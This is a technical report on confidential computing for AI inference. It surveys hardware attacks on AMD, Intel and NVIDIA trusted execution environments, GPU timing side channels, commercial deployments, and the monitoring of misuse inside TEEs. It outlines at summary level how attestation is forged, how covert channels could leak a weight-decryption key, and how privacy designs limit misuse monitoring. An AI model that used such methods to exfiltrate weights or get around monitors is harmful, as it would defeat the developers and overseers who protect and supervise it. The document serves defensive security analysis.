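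The RMPocalypse flaw affects every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5, according to the researchers' *RMPocalypse* website. At the Black Hat security conference, Schlüter (2026) described switching on debugging in production VMs, faking attestation and injecting code. The Hacker News (2025) reports a 100% success rate for stealing a VM's secrets. AMD has released fixes, according to thenote.app's *RMPocalypse*.

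INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0033* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates this SEV-SNP flaw 6.0 out of 10, or "medium". The standard scoring system lowers a flaw's score if the attacker needs administrator privileges. That makes sense for an ordinary server, whose administrator can read everything anyway, but confidential computing is meant to protect against the administrator. A model owner therefore shouldn't use these scores to decide which SEV-SNP patches can wait.

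In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, another software attack on SEV-SNP. It lets a malicious host read a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 and that AMD has issued patches for Zen 3, 4 and 5. AMD had known about the flaw since August 2025. During the eight months before publication, a fully updated server could pass attestation and still be vulnerable to anyone else who had found the flaw.

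An attacker can also exploit deterministic encryption without attaching a device to the memory bus. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes how a hypervisor can move a VM's encrypted pages around in memory, which makes the processor re-encrypt them for each new address. The hypervisor can therefore produce new ciphertexts and compare them without waiting for the VM to write a value again. AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading these ciphertexts. TEE.fail still worked on Zen 5 because an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the memory bus.

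*StackWarp* (2026), from the German security research centre CISPA, describes how a host can attack a VM without reading any plaintext. The host uses an undocumented control bit to shift the stack pointer, which tells a program where its working data is. The researchers reconstructed a 2,048-bit RSA key from the faulty signatures this caused. They also bypassed a password login and ran their own code in the VM's kernel, from which an attacker could read anything the VM holds. The attacker has to run a thread on the same processor core as the VM, so turning off hyperthreading should block the attack.

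### Firmware versions that an attacker can invent

Patches protect a model owner only if the key-release service can tell patched machines from unpatched ones. AMD tries to guarantee this by giving each firmware version its own signing key. The processor starts from a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form:

seed for version *v* = root secret, hashed (255 − *v*) times

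Hashing the root 230 times gives the seed for version 25, and hashing it once more gives the seed for version 24. Hashes can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks version 24 can compute the seeds for older versions but not for version 25, and therefore can't make the machine appear updated.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from an EPYC 7413, a processor from the Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on AMD's security processor through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that protect the secret but hadn't properly blocked writes. Anyone with the root secret can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet.

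The attacker must control the host and be able to replace its firmware, which can be done remotely through a server's management computer. AMD published a security brief on the first of the two flaws in May 2026. New firmware can't make a stolen root secret private again, and the attack code is public. An owner who wants to rely on firmware versions should probably stop releasing keys to Milan processors.

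### NVIDIA's confidential mode

Gu and colleagues tested an H100 with confidential mode on, in a server with AMD's SEV-SNP. The leaks they found, such as plaintext queue information and unprotected completion signals, are much milder than the AMD flaws. In the most serious one, some command queues in the memory shared by the processor and GPU are unprotected. A host might therefore redirect the GPU to commands it chooses, though the GPU's signature check may still reject them. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information and hiding differences in timing.

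This is a fairly good result for NVIDIA, but much of the software is closed and few outsiders have tested it. Breaking into the confidential VM is still an easier way to get the weights, so an H100 attached to an AMD processor is also exposed to the AMD flaws.

### Timing leaks between customers

Customers who share a server may learn about each other without the operator's help. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a Hopper GPU. A provider can divide the GPU into partitions for different customers. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each page of the processor's memory, and a driver moves frequently used pages closer to the GPU. The partitions share the counters and the driver, so one customer can detect another's activity by timing its own page moves.

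The attack estimated how many tokens a neighbour's language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, and distinguished between different models with around 90% accuracy or better. The setup didn't use confidential mode, and the customers ran in containers that shared one driver. In confidential mode the driver runs inside the VM, which should stop it from leaking information between VMs, but the shared counters might still leak.

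*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that separate GPUs can leak information as well. The attacker rents one GPU and times its reads from the server's main memory, which slow down when a neighbour's GPU writes to many different pages there. On five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the length of these slow periods closely tracked the length of each reply (rank correlation 0.99). For models that give short refusals, the attacker could also detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5% (guessing gives 50%).

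The attack failed on about a third of new runs, and it needs a model that constantly sends data to main memory, as models too big for the GPU do. A production setup with vLLM, which sends data in bursts, didn't leak measurably. Putting customers on separate memory controllers left the attacker doing no better than guessing. The experiments didn't include confidential mode, so that case still needs testing. The leak could well persist there, because encryption wouldn't hide the delays and confidential mode sends more data through main memory.

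Both teams also built covert channels, in which a program deliberately causes delays to signal to an accomplice. PAGE404's channel carries 8,500 bits a second, and the cross-GPU channel carries 20 bits a second. Even at the faster rate, a 200 GB compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B would take about six years to leak. The 256-bit key to the encrypted weights would take 0.03 seconds at that rate, or 13 seconds at the slower one. Malicious code inside a TEE could therefore leak the key to an accomplice, who could use it to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. This is another reason to guard the weights even when they are encrypted.

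| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The hardware and the host's software | Protected memory | New processors |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | The hardware and the host's software | Attestation and signing keys | New processors, or accepting only known machines |
| RMPocalypse and Fabricked | The host's software | VM memory and attestation | AMD's updates |
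| Heracles | The host's software | Data in VM memory | Ciphertext Hiding on Zen 5 |
| StackWarp | The host's software | Keys and control of the VM | Turning off hyperthreading |
| Root secret on Milan | The host's software and firmware | Attestation for any firmware version | Refusing Milan processors |
| Leaks in NVIDIA's confidential mode | The host's software | GPU activity | Changes to NVIDIA's software |
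| PAGE404 | An account on the same GPU | Prompt length and type of model | None from NVIDIA |
| Cross-GPU timing | An account on the same server | Reply length and refusals | Separate memory controllers |

### Attacks that vendors exclude

Chipmakers patched the ownership-table flaws because those flaws violated guarantees in the companies' own threat models, but they treat physical attacks as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position on this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the Battering RAM team the same answer.

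Intel says its multi-key memory encryption can provide additional protection against Battering RAM on some Xeon processors. The benefit probably comes from the optional authentication codes that Intel offers with it, since using several keys doesn't stop ciphertexts from repeating.

Vendors treat side channels similarly. AMD responded to *SNPeek*, a toolkit for measuring leaks from confidential VMs, by classing all of its techniques as known, documented and out of scope, though AMD has added features to Zen 5 that address some of them. NVIDIA told the PAGE404 researchers that it doesn't consider their finding a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require customers to share it. NVIDIA has a point about coarseness, since a prompt's length reveals much less than its text. But length can identify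 a standard form, and a neighbour who detects a refusal learns something about what the user asked.

The exclusion of physical attacks is harder to accept. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it, so that a cloud provider can't see what its own machines are computing. But the provider also owns the building, employs the technicians and decides who may open a server. If the threat model leaves out physical attacks, customers still have to trust the provider not to misuse its physical access, which outsiders lack.

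The chipmakers' position has a practical basis. TEE Anchor notes that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. A TEE also still stops a remote intruder or an administrator who can't enter the building. A dishonest employee acting alone would need both physical access and control of the host's software, which a large provider can assign to different people.

That defence fails if the provider is the adversary, if a government can compel the provider to cooperate, or if a developer sends weights to a customer who owns the machines. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of access, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. The Confidential Computing Consortium's test is whether an attack makes economic sense, and using a $1,000 interposer to steal weights that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4's reportedly did, plainly does.

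### Flaws and mistakes

Hardware flaws and deployment mistakes can have the same result. TEEs for virtual machines have a debug mode that lets the host read a VM's memory. Releasing weights to a VM in that mode is a deployment mistake, because the attestation shows the mode and the key-release service should have refused. The RMPocalypse hardware flaw let the host turn on debug mode in a production VM, so the host could have read the weights even if the service had checked the mode correctly.

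Unsafe code inside a TEE is also a deployment mistake. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes it from its scope, and no change to the hardware would help. Trail of Bits found environment variables and device tables that were left out of the measurement of Meta's WhatsApp system. Those omissions were deployment mistakes too, since the processors worked as AMD designed them to.

The type of failure determines who can fix it. A model owner can correct its own software and approve a new image within days. A firmware flaw has to wait for the chipmaker's patch. The operator then has to install the patch, and the key-release service has to reject older versions. If the service keeps accepting them, the owner is responsible for the remaining exposure. A weakness in the memory encryption lasts until the owner moves to different processors.

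### Would protecting less have helped?

Selective protection limits one kind of failure, bugs in the software inside the TEE, because a small enclave contains less code. StackWarp's demonstrations included bypassing OpenSSH (a remote login program) and sudo (an administrator tool), neither of which a small enclave would contain.

Protecting only part of a model's weights doesn't reduce what an attacker ends up with when the hardware fails. If a TEE held only 8% of the weights, the operator could read the other 92% before attacking anything, and breaking the TEE would supply the rest. With full protection, the operator has none of the weights until the attack succeeds. Forged attestation defeats both approaches, because the service releases the key whether it decrypts part of the model or all of it.

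Encrypting selected tensors in addition to full isolation could help. If a GPU kept its most sensitive weights encrypted in HBM, an attacker who got past its access controls still could not read those weights.

Splitting a model between a processor's TEE and an ordinary GPU probably makes some attacks easier. The two exchange activations through main memory at every layer, and the cross-GPU timing attack requires this steady traffic. The split also puts the owner's most valuable tensors in the processor's memory, where a cheap interposer can observe them. An interposer could not reach them in a confidential GPU's HBM.

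## Use on third-party clouds

Despite these flaws, several companies already run confidential inference on machines they don't own. The AI company Cohere sells it to businesses, and Apple uses it in Google's data centres. In April 2026, Google was previewing a version of Gemini for customers' premises. NVIDIA launched an option aimed at frontier developers in October and has published a blueprint for running a lab's secret model in a customer's building. All of these protect the whole inference server, unlike partitioned designs, which split a model between a TEE and exposed hardware.

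### Three ways to run a confidential GPU

NVIDIA's three forms of confidential computing include confidential virtual machines and confidential containers. With confidential virtual machines, the provider runs the hypervisor, but the hardware keeps the hypervisor out of each customer's VM. Confidential containers are for Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods. Each pod gets its own protected environment, which makes it harder for one container to pass as another on the same machine, although the key-release service still has to identify what is in each pod.

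The third form, Confidential Bare Metal, launched on 21 October 2026. Customers rent a bare-metal server whole, without the provider's hypervisor. According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), frontier developers can use Confidential Bare Metal to run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres while managing the software themselves. NVIDIA also extended its confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors. Google Cloud added support on its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks, and Cohere plans to build Confidential Bare Metal into its service.

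### Without the cloud's hypervisor

In a confidential VM, the cloud's hypervisor still starts the VM and assigns its memory. The RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Heracles and StackWarp attacks all begin with control of that host software. On bare metal, the developer runs the host, so a cloud administrator has no hypervisor to attack from and would need another way in, such as the firmware or the server's management computer. The developer therefore still has to check an attestation before loading any weights.

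A frontier developer loses little by giving up the hypervisor, because clouds use hypervisors mainly to share machines among customers, and a large developer can fill whole racks by itself. The developer also gains control over the operating system and drivers, so it can install many security fixes without waiting for the provider.

However, the lab's own host software and administrators become part of the trusted computing base. An intruder who breaks into the lab's host would be closer to the weights than one who breaks into a cloud's hypervisor. The lab could presumably also read users' prompts, since it controls the host that handles them.

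That is a problem for Cohere, whose main promise is that its own staff can't read prompts. Cohere would need a second barrier between the host and the inference server, and could use protected pods for this because NVIDIA designed its container blueprint to run on bare-metal machines.

Bare metal doesn't limit the provider's physical access to the servers.

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Kerner reports that Cohere launched Model Vault Encrypted on 16 September 2026 at the same price as its ordinary Model Vault. Each customer gets dedicated machines that combine a confidential VM with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The customer's software encrypts each request with Oblivious HTTP, a standard for sending encrypted requests through intermediaries, using keys generated inside the TEE.

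Cohere's *Security Model* states that prompts and responses are inaccessible to Cohere's staff, the cloud provider, the cluster-management software, the network and other customers. It gives no similar guarantee for the weights. The same hardware should also hide the weights, which are Cohere's own secret, from the cloud provider, but customers are paying for the privacy of their data.

Outsiders can check much of the system, but some firmware and virtual devices remain closed. Cohere builds the VM image reproducibly, and Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, compares the running machine with the registered values. Intel may therefore be vouching for its own processors, though customers can use a second service to check Intel's. Cohere's documentation describes the container images as open source, but Kerner reported at launch that Cohere had not yet published the full serving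 stack but planned to. A buyer should find out what is public before relying on an audit.

Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens once at boot or for every request. Cohere told him that every inference returns an attestation report, but if the report arrives with the reply, the client can learn of a leak only after it has happened. In Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the client protects its prompt by verifying the deployment before sending any data.

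In its primer, Cohere acknowledges that side channels, traffic patterns and outages remain risks. It is less convincing on physical attacks. Its examples, power analysis and invasive chip probing, suggest that an attacker needs a laboratory, but TEE.fail needed only a cheap memory interposer and worked on processors with the Intel and AMD technologies that Cohere uses. The primer's claim that a memory dump yields "nothing useful" is also too strong, since Heracles extracted data by comparing ciphertexts.

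### Gemini on the customer's premises

Google Distributed Cloud lets organisations run Google's services on hardware at their own sites. Buck announced a preview of Gemini on this platform, using Blackwell GPUs, in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*. He says that confidential computing hides prompts and fine-tuning data from unauthorised people, including whoever operates the infrastructure. IT-Online adds that it also protects sensitive code in the Gemini models, so it is meant to protect both Google and the customer.

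A model is harder to protect at the customer's site than in a cloud because the customer has the machine that holds Google's model, whereas in a cloud the provider has the machine and the customer brings the secret data. A dishonest customer could attack the server for months without a guard noticing, and chipmakers don't promise that their chips will resist that kind of attack. Buck doesn't describe any way for outsiders to check the system.

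In its blueprint for on-premises models, NVIDIA proposes the same division of control. The model provider alone would control the weights and source code, while the customer would decide which inputs enter, where outputs go and what the system may log. Some companies already sell similar arrangements. NVIDIA says Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use its confidential mode to protect model weights on customers' premises, and that Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for voice models.

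### Apple in Google's data centres

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too complex for its devices. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* aims to keep each user's data from everyone else, including Apple and Google. It doesn't promise to hide the weights of the models, which Apple built with Google using Gemini technology.

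Besides using TEEs, Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. These measures address the forged attestations that TEE.fail made possible. A thief with an Intel signing key from a second-hand server would fail both checks, because the server isn't in the ledger and the second vendor hasn't attested to it.

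The protection against Google itself is weaker. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Titan as a root of trust for the platform. If Titan provides one of the two attestations, Google made one of the chips used to verify its own data centre.

Apple also tries to limit the damage from software bugs. A separate process reads the incoming network data for each request, and the inference software restarts often, so an intruder can't stay in it for long. The attested keys are kept in another confidential VM that takes no outside input.

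Apple promises to publish all the software in compiled form and to give security researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Apple and Google also developed an open-source host system for the service. But Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so the earliest users had fewer of them.

### Google's and Meta's own systems

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, on its own machines, so the service has to keep out Google itself. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a chain of servers in which the user's device checks the first server, and that server checks the others before passing on any data. The CPUs use AMD's SEV-SNP. The models run on TPUs, Google's own accelerators, which have a hardened platform that Google calls "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform accepts only attested programs and has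 no remote login.

Google publishes hashes of the server programs. Hashes don't show what the programs do, so Apple's plan to publish the programs themselves allows much closer inspection. Google's internal systems decide whether a server passes attestation, though Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Google paid NCC Group for an outside review (NCC Group, 2025). Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days reviewing the architecture, the encrypted channels and the TPU platform. The review excluded the phone apps and AMD's confidential-computing platform, SEV-SNP. The AMD exclusion matters because RMPocalypse and Fabricked both broke SEV-SNP, although Google may have patched its machines before either attack became public.

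Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp has had unusually detailed public scrutiny, including the Trail of Bits review. Its weaknesses are therefore better known than its competitors', but that is no reason to think it is less secure.

| System | Status | Operator to be kept out | Data it promises to protect | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Vault Encrypted | On sale since September 2026 | Cloud provider and Cohere | Prompts and replies | Attestation and reproducible builds, but not all firmware |
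| Gemini on premises | In preview in April 2026 | Whoever runs the customer's machines | Prompts, fine-tuning data and Gemini's code | No method announced with the preview |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Introduced in June 2026, with protections added gradually | Google and Apple | User data | Hardware ledger, published programs and research servers, as promised by Apple |
| Private AI Compute | Released in November 2025 | Google | User data | Hashes and a partial audit |
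| Meta's Private Processing | In use | Meta | WhatsApp messages | Outside audits, which found that the images weren't reproducible |

### What frontier developers have disclosed

Most of these promises concern prompts, and much less is public about how frontier developers protect weights from the companies that host them. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a design guide, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic serves its Claude models as the guide describes.

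Anthropic would find it difficult to protect its model weights in trusted hardware everywhere it runs them. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that Anthropic uses all three major cloud companies and runs its models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Protecting the copy on one kind of chip doesn't help if a thief can take the copy on another.

According to the same article, TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. Google's description of its hardened TPU platform seems to contradict this, but Google describes the platform as part of its own service, so a developer renting TPUs may not get the same protection.

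In April 2026, OpenAI was running some of ChatGPT's inference on GB200 and GB300 racks at Google Cloud. Buck describes a preview on a different GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, as the first confidential Blackwell offering in the cloud, so OpenAI's weights on those racks were probably running without NVIDIA's confidential mode. Google announced in October that this mode is available on the GB300 machines, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has turned it on.

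### The dispute over provider insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets security standards for its models. In an online exchange about version 2.2, a critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy because it couldn't stop a senior insider at a cloud provider from stealing Claude's weights. The critic imagined an Amazon executive walking up to an inference server and copying the weights from the hardware. The critic cited the confidential inference paper as Anthropic's own account of what cloud providers still lacked.

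A defender replied that a missing technical barrier doesn't prove that the overall protection is inadequate. Companies routinely make up for such gaps with audits, guards and restrictions on staff, and Anthropic could greatly reduce the risk by checking that Amazon does this well. The defender added that the large clouds handle top-secret work for the US government, so they presumably know how to control insiders, but conceded that removing the need to trust the provider wouldn't settle the matter, since cloud companies employ former state hackers.

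Much of this was conjecture. The defender believed that Claude's weights already ran inside a locked-down TEE, with keys released only as needed, but offered no evidence. The critic believed that Claude ran in ordinary Amazon data centres as well as the top-secret ones, but had only very weak evidence. One or two Anthropic employees, who weren't up to date and wouldn't commit themselves, had not seemed surprised when the critic asked them about it.

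The critic is right that physical access is a serious threat. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail support this, and chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. But none of those attacks copied a large model out of a GPU's memory, and an executive would still have to get past colleagues, cameras and records of who opened which server. Whether Anthropic met its standard depends on what its providers actually do and whether the policy was meant to cover their most senior staff, neither of which the exchange established.

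### Monitoring for misuse

AI companies monitor prompts and replies for misuse, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack. If the hardware hides prompts from the company, its staff can't review them. NVIDIA's on-premises blueprint also lets the customer decide what the system logs, so a lab's most capable model could run at a customer's site without the lab seeing how people use it.

Keeping prompts for review can also lead customers to use a model less. Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy.

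One proposal is to run the monitor inside the TEE, where a classifier reads the prompt and reply in plaintext and blocks the request if it detects misuse. That way, nobody outside the TEE has to see the text. Google may already do something like this, since NCC Group lists "AI Safety Modules" among the parts of Private AI Compute that it reviewed.

Blocking a request is the easy part. A company may also want its staff to examine suspicious conversations, and then false alarms become a privacy problem. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are real misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would flag:

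100 × 0.9 = 90 harmful requests

999,900 × 0.001 = about 1,000 harmless ones

If the TEE released every flagged conversation, about eleven out of twelve would come from innocent users.

The TEE could release only a yes-or-no flag instead. The company could publish the code that controls the output to prove to users that nothing else leaves. It could keep the classifier's weights secret so that attackers couldn't practise against a copy, but then users wouldn't know what triggers a flag. A dishonest company could load a classifier that flags a politician's name and learn which users had mentioned it. An independent auditor could test the classifier inside a TEE and certify the exact version, but would have to repeat this with every update.

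Some privacy features also make it harder to detect misuse or act on it. In Google's system, one server checks the user's device and issues an anonymous token, and the inference servers receive the token but not the user's identity. A monitor can refuse a bad request, but Google can't identify which account to close. Apple requires its servers to keep no data after a request, so a monitor there couldn't detect someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions over several weeks.

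Google's system can report statistics that contain enough random noise to hide any individual. A company could use these to learn that a certain kind of misuse was rising, and then tighten its classifier for everyone. But to find the people responsible, it would have to let the TEE remember users and identify some of them, under rules that are fixed in the measured code and that users can read before they send a prompt.
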